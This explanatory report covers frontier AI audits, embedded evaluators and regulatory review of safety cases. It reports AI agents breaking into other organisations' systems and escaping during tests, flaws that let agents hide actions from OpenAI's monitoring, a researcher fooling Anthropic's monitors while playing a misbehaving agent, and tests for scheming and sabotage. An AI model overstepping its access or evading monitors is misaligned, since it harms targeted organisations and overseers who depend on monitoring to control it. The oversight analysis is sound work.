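In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Britain has no regulator for frontier AI, so reporters asked the ICO what it would do. On 3 August it replied that it was "monitoring developments closely", according to CNA's *UK regulator says it is monitoring developments after rogue AI agent hacks*. LBC's *UK data watchdog monitors rogue AI agents after multiple hacking incidents* reports that the ICO had announced no formal investigation or enforcement by then.

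By October, the ICO had made enquiries with OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and AISI. It asked several developers and their testing partners what risk assessments and safeguards they had in place at the time. It also asked companies and experts to submit evidence by 20 November on how organisations manage the data-protection risks of AI agents. It plans to use the answers in new guidance and a statutory code. Its director of technology regulation, Richard Nevinson, said the autonomy of agents is "not an excuse for poor compliance".

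These are good questions for any regulator to ask after such an incident, but the ICO can only pursue some of the answers. If an agent entered a server and copied users' names and email addresses, its developer might be responsible for that data under British law. The ICO could then ask why the developer had not foreseen this, and whether it should have written an impact assessment. The organisation that the agent broke into might also have to defend its security. (The Bulgarian ruling came after Brexit, so British courts can consider it but don't have to follow it.)

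If the agent had instead reached a pump controller and stopped the pumps without using any personal data, the ICO would have had little basis to act. A developer could also truthfully tell the ICO that its agent collected no personal data, and the ICO would learn nothing from this about how much damage the agent could do.

The ICO might not be the best regulator for this even with a wider remit, because it was set up to protect people's information and would need specialists in cyberattacks and weapons. ITPro's *Reports* also notes that the ICO proposed in July to give innovators temporary relief from parts of data-protection law, which makes a crackdown on AI companies less likely. The government decides how to handle the wider danger. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said in August that the government would consider regulating advanced models if voluntary testing no longer did enough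 to protect the public.

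## Independent audits and outside evaluators

The developer of model M wrote its own safety claim, built the argument and gathered most of the evidence. Outsiders still have to trust that the filter it tested is the one customers use, and that nobody left out an unfavorable result. An auditor can check both points against stated criteria and give a written opinion. Outside evaluators such as METR usually only test a model or a safeguard and report what they found, without judging whether the company meets a standard.

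### How an audit proceeds

Suppose M's developer hires an auditor to examine how it tests and maintains M's chemistry filter. They first agree to limit the audit to version 3 of M and one year of records. A narrow scope can make an accurate audit misleading. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, point out that a company runs many models at once, so a good result for its public product may not apply to a riskier version that only its staff use. The auditor should state what it left out and why.

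The next step is to set the criteria. "The developer tests its filter adequately" is useless as a criterion, because almost any amount of testing could satisfy it. In its safety framework, the developer promises more specifically that outside testers will attack the filter at least 3,000 times before each release, and that the head of safety will approve every later change. An auditor can check whether the developer kept each promise.

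The auditor needs access to the test records, the staff who ran the tests and the live service. If a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors can.

Auditors take samples because they can't check everything. Suppose the developer changed the filter 400 times during the year. The auditor picks 60 changes at random and finds that the head of safety approved them all. By the 3/n rule, as many as 1 in 20 changes, or about 20 of the 400, could still lack approval. The auditor has to choose the sample, since the developer would be tempted to supply its best examples. The auditor also repeats some of the red team's attacks on the live service to confirm that customers get the filter the developer tested.

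Before finishing the report, the auditor shows the developer its draft findings so that the developer can correct factual errors. Brundage and colleagues propose keeping the developer's objections on record so that readers can see what changed. The final report gives the audit's scope, the level of assurance, and the auditor's opinion and reasons. The developer's board gets the full version, and the public usually gets one with confidential details removed.

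### Passing one audit and failing another

M's developer passes the audit because the auditor finds that it kept both promises. Outside testers made 3,000 attempts, none of which succeeded, and the head of safety approved every change in the sample.

A different auditor checks the same records against the developer's safety claim instead. The claim is that the filter fails on at most about 1 attempt in 80,000, and 3,000 attempts without a failure are far too few to establish that. This auditor has to report that the evidence does not support the claim, even though the developer fully followed its policy.

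Checking compliance is still worthwhile, because a safety policy protects nobody if staff ignore it. It is also much easier than checking whether a model is safe, since the auditor can compare records with promises and needs little knowledge of chemistry. But when a company announces "independent auditors found us fully compliant", many readers will think somebody has checked the model's safety.

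Developers can also pass compliance audits more easily by making vague commitments. If M's framework had promised only to "test safeguards rigorously", the developer could have passed with 300 attempts. Brundage and colleagues report that there are not yet any agreed criteria for frontier AI detailed enough for auditors to use, so auditors still rely heavily on what companies have written about themselves.

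### How sure the auditor has to be

In other industries, auditors offer two levels of confidence. For **limited assurance**, they mostly ask questions and read documents, and report that they found no reason to think the company's statement is wrong. For **reasonable assurance**, they gather enough evidence of their own to say that the statement is correct in all important respects. This level of confidence is high, but auditors can still miss a well-hidden fraud.

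Evaluators of AI models often word their findings cautiously. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* summarises a July 2026 assessment in which the organisation tested GPT-5.6 Sol for deception and sabotage. Apollo "did not find evidence" that the model posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than the comparison models. The risk could still be high if those models were also dangerous, or if Apollo's tests did not bring out scheming.

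Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which differ mainly in how much the auditor has to trust the company. They say their cost estimates are very uncertain.

| Level | Length and rough cost | What the auditor can examine | What the auditor can still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Several versions of one model, some internal documents, a few key staff | Differences between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
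| 2. Moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Models without safeguards, samples of training logs, the safety case, staff from several departments | Problems outside the samples; secret training runs |
| 3. High | Several years; several million dollars a year | Every model, decision and relevant internal message | Sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
| 4. Very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Everything, with surprise inspections, checks on the hardware and several independent teams | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

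At level 1, an auditor might report that it used a model for three weeks and found no evidence that the model could reliably help with novel cyberattacks. At level 2, it might report that it repeated the company's own tests and confirmed that the company followed its release procedure. An auditor could rule out deception by a determined company only at level 4. Brundage and colleagues think governments may need that level of assurance if they ever have to verify an agreement between the United States and China.

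The paper recommends level 1 for frontier AI in general and level 2 soon for the leading companies. Its assessment in January 2026 was that level 1 was already achievable and level 2 would be by the middle of the year. Levels 3 and 4 might follow in 2027 with heavy investment. Several of the paper's 48 authors work for organisations that would probably carry out such audits, including METR, Apollo and Transluce, so they have an interest in the proposal as well as relevant experience.

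The levels are useful even to someone who doubts the cost estimates, because a phrase like "independently audited" doesn't specify what the audit could detect. A level 2 audit would catch a company that was careless about its tests, but probably not one that trained a dangerous model in secret.

### Independence and the auditor's fee

The company under audit usually chooses and pays the auditor. Even if the fee does not depend on the result, an auditor that wants the work next year has a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose financial ties, keep auditing separate from consulting, and wait before moving staff to or from a company they audit. They would also bar the lead auditor from owning shares in the company.

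Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to avoid relying on any one client. Other professions often see a danger when a single client provides 10% or 15% of a firm's yearly fees, but few companies build frontier models. An auditor with five such clients paying equal fees and no other work would receive 20% of its income from each. At level 3, Brundage and colleagues would have someone other than the audited company pay. A regulator could, for example, collect a levy from developers and appoint the auditors itself.

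An auditor can depend on a company without taking its money. METR said it "did not take payment from OpenAI" for its investigation of the attack on Hugging Face, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. But METR could not have done the work without OpenAI's permission to enter its building. A research group that hopes to be invited back may soften its criticism or accept terms it would otherwise refuse. A legal right of access would remove much of this pressure.

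### Illinois's yearly audit

Illinois was the first American state to give auditors something like that right. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that the governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. The bill had passed the state's House by 110 votes to none, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). It uses the same computing power and revenue thresholds as California's SB 53. From 1 January 2028, each large frontier developer must hire an independent third party to audit its compliance every year. A company that first qualifies after that date has 90 days to begin.

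The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* prohibits the developer and auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and the developer can't make any payment depend on the audit's result. The auditor must have experience working with experts in frontier model safety. It can see all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents, but the developer can require it to read them on site and can restrict note-taking. The access clause does not mention interviewing staff.

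The auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied", describes any material deviations, and assesses the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior people responsible have enough authority. The lead auditor signs the report. Within 30 days of receiving it, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state.

This audit mostly checks compliance with a framework that the developer writes itself, as in California, so M's developer would pass with its 3,000 attempts. Auditors could go further, because the section they audit also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If the developer had published its claim that M's chemical risk was below 1 in 20,000, a thorough auditor would have to ask what supported the figure. The ban excludes statements that were reasonable and made in good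 faith, so the auditor might conclude that the claim was wrong but lawful.

According to Levi and colleagues, a developer that skips the audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. A developer could therefore pay less for skipping its first audit than for a level 2 audit. The act also requires only one audit a year, regardless of releases, so a company could launch several models between audits.

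### California's registered auditors

California has regulated AI auditors before requiring companies to hire them. On 9 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws, which Mondaq summarises. One of them, AB 1405, requires anyone who audits an AI company's controls for compliance with state law to register with the state from 2029. Auditors may not evaluate their own earlier work or assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, held major responsibility at the audited company for the matter being audited. Each report must describe the audit's limitations and any fixes the company needs to make. The state can remove auditors from the register.

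Under SB 813, an auditor that shows expertise in assessing AI risks can choose to seek a higher status as an Independent Verification Organization, and must then report regularly on its methods and funding. A California Assembly committee's analysis of an earlier version of the bill shows that lawmakers considered two kinds of audit, one to check compliance with state law and one to assess a system against an "advanced safety standard". The law's effect will depend greatly on whether California develops standards of the second, more demanding kind.

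A developer has one legal reason to volunteer for an audit under SB 813. If someone sues it over harm that its model caused, having had the audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. According to Mondaq, the phrase is unclear, but courts may count the audit in the company's favour. That would be sensible if the audit examined the safeguard that failed, but much less so if the auditor had only confirmed that the company published its documents on time.

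Nine days after signing the laws, Newsom ordered officials to move faster and publish the requirements for the higher status by 1 May 2027. Mondaq gives two dates for opening the auditor register, 1 May and 1 December 2027, so auditors should confirm the date in the order itself. Newsom also asked for recommendations by 16 November 2026 on stronger measures, such as placing verifiers inside AI companies to check the companies' risk assessments.

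### Outside checks in the EU Code and the White House Accord

The EU's Code of Practice requires outside testing of models but not an audit of the company. For each systemic risk, a signatory must test the model and also have qualified independent evaluators test it. It can skip the outside testing if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it searched early and could not find suitable evaluators. In that case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. The second exception may matter in practice, because few organisations can test for biological weapons risks or sabotage by a model.

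President Trump and six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press reported that the Accord provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary and cannot be enforced in court. Still, when OpenAI announced agreements with four outside groups in November, it cited its commitment under the Accord to independent assessment of its safety controls, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

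### What social media audits have taught

The EU already has a system for auditing risks to society. Under its Digital Services Act, online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must pay for an independent audit every year. The auditor checks, among other things, whether the company has assessed and reduced "systemic risks", such as damage to elections, public health or children's wellbeing. These risks are closer to those of frontier AI than anything a financial audit covers.

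The rules require reasonable assurance. For each duty, the auditor gives a conclusion that is positive, positive with comments, or negative, and one negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. Most of the first reports, published from late 2024, had a negative overall opinion even though the companies had passed on most individual duties. This strict rule stops a company from offsetting a serious failure with good results on other duties. It also makes the overall opinion less informative, since a platform with one minor breach gets the same opinion as a platform with twenty serious ones.

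Some auditors gave no conclusion on duties that the European Commission was already investigating. The law allows this if the auditor explains why, and an auditor has good reason not to pre-empt the regulator on a disputed point of law. But this left readers with the least information about the duties where officials suspected a problem.

The EU's Digital Services Act requires measures against systemic risk to be "reasonable, proportionate and effective", but sets no limit on how much risk may remain. An auditor can check that a platform wrote a risk assessment and carried out the measures in it, but accountancy has no settled method for deciding whether elections are safe enough. An AI law that required auditors to judge whether catastrophic risk was "acceptable" would have the same problem unless it set a threshold.

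### What METR and Redwood found at OpenAI

From 21 July to 11 August 2026, one researcher each from METR and Redwood Research examined the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents. They could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI accompanied them on site and lent them devices that never left the building.

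METR and Redwood found a weakness that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's internal monitoring system, and a possible way for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to escape its restrictions and do anything that the person running it could do. CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* adds that two settings could switch off monitoring for new agents. The researchers estimated that only 75% to 94% of internal traffic from agents using OpenAI's stronger models was eligible for monitoring. OpenAI was expanding the system at the time and later said that it had fixed every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not checked the fixes.

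The researchers learned more by trying to defeat OpenAI's monitoring system than they would have from reviewing the company's policies, which would probably have confirmed only that the system existed and that staff used it. Earlier the same year, a METR researcher ran a similar test inside Anthropic (METR, 2026). Playing a misbehaving AI agent, the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the plan almost at once if they had also covered the researcher's notes, so METR thought current models would find it very hard to succeed.

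The public knows much less than OpenAI does about the summer review because OpenAI received a 61-page report, while METR and Redwood published only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact that summary, and the researchers could not independently reveal what it had removed. Terms have varied between projects. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the post on METR's June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. According to beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR's August report on the Hugging Face attack said that, except where noted, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to the report's conclusions. A company gives up little by allowing such a statement, and without it readers can't tell whether a summary is short because little went wrong or because the company removed important material.

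### OpenAI's four assessors

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire to place assessors inside the company. The newsletter thezvi quotes the terms at length.

| Assessor | Task | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Assess whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether OpenAI would notice | OpenAI selects the staff whom Apollo can interview |
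| METR | Look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than the survey METR had proposed |
| Transluce | Examine the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Cannot publish results about models that only OpenAI uses |
| Goodfire | Study the inner workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo's task is the closest to auditing a safety case. Six people will spend four months testing four claims about subversion, meaning attempts by a model to work against its developer's intentions:

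1. Training did not give models an incentive to subvert.
2. Strong tests and red teams do not bring out subversion.
3. Models have not attempted it while OpenAI staff were using them.
4. OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

Each of these claims could turn out to be false, which makes them far better criteria than a promise to test carefully. But they depend on evidence with known weaknesses. If a model can recognise a test, its good behaviour in tests is weaker support for the second claim. The third claim needs records of what agents did, and METR and Redwood found that some traffic had not been eligible for monitoring. Apollo will have to say whether the missing records are few enough not to matter.

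OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, including evidence behind a conclusion, but it can't ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. It can't publish what OpenAI's employees tell it unless it establishes the information independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal. These terms are considerably better than those for the summer review, because readers will at least know where information is missing.

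### Does this count as employee-like access?

In September, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access", but many safety researchers think the November agreements fall well short. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, said that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seemed able to talk to employees (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before they can have a substantive conversation, a condition that someone who wants to report a cover-up is unlikely to accept.

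Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI. Tomek Korbak, who was OpenAI's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigators before it fired him, accused OpenAI of quietly retreating from Altman's promise.

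OpenAI replies that no standards yet exist for this work and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. It says assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list. Lama Ahmad, who leads the programme, argues that assessors are getting the tools and models that matter most for the claims they are assessing. Companies also worry that evaluators could pass secrets to a rival, since the same few organisations work for several of them.

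OpenAI's answer is reasonable for a narrow technical question, since Transluce can judge whether a set of tests is good without reading staff messages. It is a poor answer when the question is whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules in practice. thezvi notes that none of the four groups is assigned to check this. If staff had skipped a test to meet a deadline, an auditor would learn about it from internal messages and unplanned conversations.

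Employee-like access is most useful to assessors who also have months to use it and enough people to read what they find. The three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days on site and so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, said afterwards that the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

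### Accenture and the reviews of Anthropic's reports

Anthropic promised embedded evaluators before OpenAI did. In September it announced that the consulting firm Accenture would send staff to test the safety of its most advanced models, according to World Journal's *OpenAI安全評估提前到訓練階段 AI雙雄新模型「降價」搶客*. Accenture has far more people than METR or Apollo, and long experience of working inside other companies under confidentiality rules. It is also Anthropic's business partner and helps clients adopt Claude models, so even if it tests honestly, it earns money when customers trust the product it is testing. Illinois will forbid an auditor and a developer from having a financial interest in each other, but its act does not define "financial interest", so courts may have to decide whether this partnership counts.

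Anthropic has also let outsiders review its arguments about risk. METR reviewed the company's 2025 report on sabotage by its models and agreed that the risk was very low, but disagreed with some of the reasoning. This kind of review differs from testing a model because the reviewer judges whether the evidence supports the conclusion. It is closer to what M's second auditor did, and it can expose a weak step in the argument that more testing would not reveal. But the reviewer can measure the risk only against Anthropic's verbal ratings, such as "very low".

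## How a regulator reviews a safety case, and how review fails

An auditor can only give an opinion on M's safety case, but a regulator may be able to stop the release. British nuclear and offshore inspectors have made such decisions for decades and have written down how they do it. The European Commission gained strong powers over general-purpose AI models in August 2026, but it has no duty to judge a model before release.

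### How British inspectors work through a case

Suppose M's developer needed a regulator to accept its claim about chemical attacks before release. For North Sea installations, the Offshore Major Accident Regulator's *Framework Diagram* (2021) gives the regulator 180 days to decide on a production platform and 90 days for other installations or major changes.

| Days, for a production platform | What happens |
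|---|---|
| 0 | The operator submits its case |
| 2–15 | A manager checks the case and returns it if it has little prospect of acceptance |
| 16–30 | Specialists agree which parts each will examine |
| 16–104 | Specialists raise problems, and the operator answers formally |
| 85–120 | The manager checks progress and may seek an extension |
| 171–175 | The manager makes a recommendation |
| 176–180 | A designated decision-maker accepts or rejects the case |

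A regulator first checks whether the case is complete enough to review. *Guidance on Mechanics of Assessment* (Dallas, 2022) tells ONR's inspectors not to be "unduly reticent" about rejecting a submission that fails to demonstrate safety, and to name the specific shortfalls. It also warns them about cases with a lot of evidence and hardly any argument. M's developer would have this problem if it sent 3,000 red-team transcripts without explaining why those attacks resemble the ones real customers would try. Another ONR guide, *Safety cases*, says operators should disclose where they used AI to draft the case or do the analysis, which an AI company may well have done.

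The inspector then looks for the steps the claim depends on most. Inspectors can rarely read everything, so they review the main claims broadly and spend most of their time on whatever is most significant, novel or uncertain. In M's case this would include the estimate that 200 customers a year will seek help with an attack, because no test of the model can check it.

Dallas also recommends a "deep thin slice", in which the inspector follows one narrow point through every layer of documents. If the work on that point is careless, the rest often is too. To check the claim that M's filter stopped every attack, the inspector might go from the safety case to the red team's report, then to the test logs, and then to the filter's settings during the tests.

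The inspector should work out what a good submission would contain before reading much of the developer's. The worst faults are often omissions, and a reader who starts from the developer's text can easily miss them. An inspector who had already written down "attacks in other languages" would notice if M's case didn't mention them.

The inspector then questions the developer. If a manager says in a meeting that the filter was running throughout the tests, and the whole result depends on this, the inspector should ask for the records and, if none exist, have the developer repeat the tests. On a side issue, the inspector can accept someone's word but should record that person's name.

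Inspectors can bring in outside specialists, who may advise but not decide. For M, the specialists could attack the live filter with methods that the developer's red team never tried.

M's developer has 3,000 clean attempts and needs about 240,000, so a regulator working this way could not accept the claim as written. It could refuse the release, or allow a smaller one to vetted chemists on condition that the developer reports every successful jailbreak. The developer would then need a new claim for that setting. Offshore operators must also revise their safety cases to include the results of the review.

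Developers will press for a quick answer. Dallas accepts that inspectors who are short of time may sample fewer areas, but says they must still examine each one just as rigorously.

### What the European Commission can demand

The European Commission's AI Office prefers to start informally, through technical discussions with companies, and may use its formal powers where those discussions are not enough, according to the Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*.

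The European Commission's *Article 91* lets officials request a provider's documentation and any other information they need to assess compliance. Under *Article 92*, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, they can evaluate the model themselves if that information is insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk, for instance after an alert from the EU AI Act's panel of independent scientists.

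The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) gives officials more access for these evaluations than any outside evaluator has described having. They can ask for access to the model's weights, its source code and the computers that host it, and for every level of access that employees have. They can also make the company switch off logging that would reveal what they tested, so that the company can't prepare for the next test.

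Before August, access was voluntary. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reports that when Anthropic was under pressure to open its Mythos model to EU institutions, a Commission spokesman could only promise to secure access, if needed, once the new powers began.

Officials can appoint independent experts to do the testing. They must consider any contracts an expert has had with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months when judging that expert's independence. The groups with the most experience of frontier models, such as METR and Apollo, signed agreements with OpenAI in November. The regulation does not automatically exclude them, but the Commission may have to choose between the most experienced evaluators and those with the fewest ties to providers.

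After that, the Commission can ask a provider to fix the problem, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The European Commission's *Article 93* sets different conditions for some of these requests. Officials can require measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation and legal representatives, but that clause leaves out Article 55, on systemic risk. They can require a provider to reduce a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". An inconclusive evaluation would probably not meet this test, so the burden of proof falls partly on the regulator, whereas a British inspector can refuse a case because the evidence is inconclusive. The clause on restriction and withdrawal doesn't contain the same condition, but any measure must still be necessary and appropriate.

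The implementing regulation also lets the Commission keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if there is an urgent risk of serious damage. This emergency power is the nearest thing in EU law to refusing a release. The Commission needs initial evidence that the provider broke the Act, so it can't use the power merely because a safety argument is weak.

### The first requests, and the questions that followed

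The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's date of 29 August can't be right, because two outlets reported the requests on 26 August. In one of those reports, MLex's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, Borak (2026) wrote that more than 30 companies had received one.

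Most of the requests concerned copyright and summaries of training data. Developers of some of the most advanced models also had to answer questions about safety. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission asked how these developers stop people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model after release. These questions are mostly about process, so a developer could answer all of them well without showing that its model's risk is acceptable.

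Mätzler, whose firm represents AI providers in the EU, found the document's title, "Simple request for information", misleading. The AI Office expected companies to have already worked out whether their models fall under the Act, drafted their documentation, appointed a representative, and either signed the Code of Practice or found another way to comply. Companies with systemic-risk models got extra questions on Article 55. Even a simple request is mandatory, since Article 91 says the provider "shall supply" the information.

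The Commission first named recipients in October, when its technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said they included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese firms (dpa's *KI-Angriffe* (2026)). The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reports that the two American companies had told officials about their agents' break-ins before the public learned of them. But the Commission judged the documents they volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which cites Euronews.

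In the autumn, the Commission asked further questions about how many incidents there had been, where they affected the EU, and how each company had changed its risk assessment, security and safety practices in response (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It also asked about reports that new frontier models are harder to monitor.

Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers these incidents, because it exempts some research and the agents escaped during the companies' internal tests. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* also reports that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies in December 2026 or January 2027. Officially, the Commission said only that it had sent requests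 and was assessing the replies. M's claim has a similar gap, because it covers what customers do with M after release but not what M might do in the developer's own tests.

### Who does the reviewing in Brussels

In July 2026 the AI Office had 145 staff, of whom 38 worked on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). AP reported that the office was adding 38 people, but Soares describes these posts as a proposal that depends on the EU's 2027 budget.

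Britain's offshore regulator had 226 staff a year after it started, and it oversaw a technology engineers had understood for decades. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reports that the research group Pour Demain recommends at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Chloé Touzet of the campaign group SaferAI wants the EU AI Office to focus on the few companies with the most capable models. That seems sensible, since a small team could examine three or four models in depth but not thirty.

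The Commission is also building secure facilities to test advanced models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). In an open letter that Uuk describes, Pour Demain and other groups argue that the Commission needs these facilities because the most demanding duties currently depend on what companies declare about themselves.

### Releases held back without published criteria

In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order on cybersecurity and AI that set up a testing programme for frontier models. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, argues in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* that the programme worked as compulsory licensing. The administration had revoked public access to Anthropic's Fable model over security fears, and OpenAI appeared to be limiting GPT-5.6 to a small group of American companies at the government's request.

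Ball mainly complained that nobody, including the officials making the decision, knew what a company had to show to get a model released. He expected officials to keep refusing approval until they had a standard that reassured them. Each week of delay is expensive for developers, because they recover much of a model's cost in the few months before competitors catch up.

The administration said the programme was voluntary. It relied on classified tests, and the government was reportedly working on a standard. Ball agreed that the security concerns were serious. He is not a neutral observer, and his essay carries a disclaimer that it does not give OpenAI's views. The refusals didn't last as long as he feared, since OpenAI launched the more capable GPT-6 Astra in September. The launch doesn't show that the government had settled on criteria by then.

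A government has good reasons to keep some tests secret, since publishing them could help attackers and let companies train their models to pass. But it can still publish the level of risk it will accept and the kinds of evidence it wants. HSE's *Safety Cases* shows that Britain's offshore regulator publishes the principles it uses to assess safety cases and a procedure for finely balanced decisions. If a regulator publishes nothing similar, a developer can't tell whether more testing would help, and a refused company has no standard to appeal to.

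### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, an RAF Nimrod surveillance aircraft, XV230, caught fire over southern Afghanistan just after refuelling in mid-air. It exploded before the crew could land, killing all 14 people on board. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, concluded that leaking or overflowing fuel had probably touched a very hot air duct beside a fuel tank. The danger built up over 20 years. The duct was part of the original design, engineers connected a cooling system to it around 1979, and a decade later they made mid-air refuelling a permanent feature.

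The Nimrod had a safety case, which three organisations produced between 2001 and 2005. Haddon-Cave thought a careful one would have found the fire risk and saved the aircraft. He blamed all three:

- BAE Systems, the author, left more than 40% of the hazards "open" and over 30% unclassified. At the handover it gave its customer the impression that the work was complete.
- The Ministry of Defence's Nimrod project team, the customer, gave the task to a relatively junior person with too little supervision. It didn't read the reports carefully, and it rated the fire hazard from the duct "tolerable".
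- QinetiQ, the independent adviser, supported signing off the work without having read BAE's reports.

These failures stemmed from an assumption that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for over 30 years. People who believed that had little reason to look hard for dangers, so they treated the safety case as paperwork. Each organisation could also feel reassured by the involvement of the other two. The customer, for example, had an expert author and an independent adviser, and neither had raised concerns.

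Examining just one of the open hazards in depth would probably have exposed the problem. The same mistake would be just as easy to make with an AI model. Two years without a catastrophe could persuade a developer that its model is safe, and an outside assessor who read only the summary wouldn't find out if the developer was wrong. ONR's guide for inspectors now has an appendix on the shortcomings and traps of the Nimrod case.

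### Leveson's objection and the replies

Nancy Leveson, the MIT engineer who developed STPA, thinks the problem goes beyond badly written cases. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), she argues that asking people to show that a system is safe encourages them to look for evidence that it is. Psychologists call this confirmation bias. People give more weight to evidence that supports their conclusion and often don't notice what they have left out. Leveson would instead have engineers look for ways the system could be unsafe, and would judge them by what they find.

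Haddon-Cave accepted much of this diagnosis but wanted to reform safety cases, not abolish them. He asked for short, readable documents, written mainly by the people who operate the equipment rather than by consultants. Bloomfield and Rushby propose that people look for defeaters, or possible faults in the argument, as they build it. This helps only if the people searching want to find faults. Having a list of hazards to investigate was not enough for the team that wrote the Nimrod safety case.

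Under the British inspection method, an inspector writes down what a safety case should contain before reading it, and so is less likely to adopt the author's view of the system. But inspectors base those expectations on long experience and established good practice. A regulator reviewing the first safety case for a new kind of AI model has little of either, and may take its idea of a good case from the developer.

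Leveson's objection probably applies most strongly to frontier AI at its current stage. A regulator could reduce the danger by requiring a hazard analysis before the developer writes its argument, done by a separate team that doesn't have to reach a conclusion.

### Do safety cases reduce accidents?

Nobody has shown convincingly that safety cases improve safety. Controlled experiments are impractical, and a country that introduces safety cases usually changes much else at the same time. When Britain introduced them offshore after the Piper Alpha disaster, it also replaced the offshore regulator and rewrote many of its other rules, while operators improved their equipment.

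Disasters are also too rare for their number to show whether safety regulations work. No British platform has had an accident on the scale of Piper Alpha in the 33 years since the offshore regulations took effect, but Piper Alpha was the only accident of that scale in the previous 21 years of production. If the rate had stayed at one in 21 years, the chance of 33 years without another would be about one in five.

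The US Navy has a better record with a different method. It lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963, then introduced a programme called SUBSAFE, with detailed requirements and strict checks of physical evidence. It has not lost a SUBSAFE-certified submarine since. Luck can't easily explain such a large change, although better technology may explain part of it. The record suggests that prescriptive rules can work very well for a known hazard, in this case flooding.

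Research on safety cases mostly records what practitioners think of them. *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?* (Sujan et al., 2016) reviewed their use in six British industries. It suggested that hospitals might do better to use safety cases to set out risks than to prove to a regulator that the risks are acceptable, partly because some industries had turned safety cases into a box-ticking exercise. A legislator who wants safety cases for AI can reasonably argue that they open a developer's reasoning to challenge, but can't promise that they will prevent a given number of accidents.

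### Safety cases for automated vehicles

Automated driving is the closest test of whether safety cases can work for systems that learn from data. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act, which became law in May 2024, requires the government to set safety principles under which self-driving vehicles will be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The Law Commissions, whose report led to the Act, recommended that companies submit a safety case to get a vehicle authorised. The scheme needs further regulations, and the government has planned to have it fully running in the second half of 2027.

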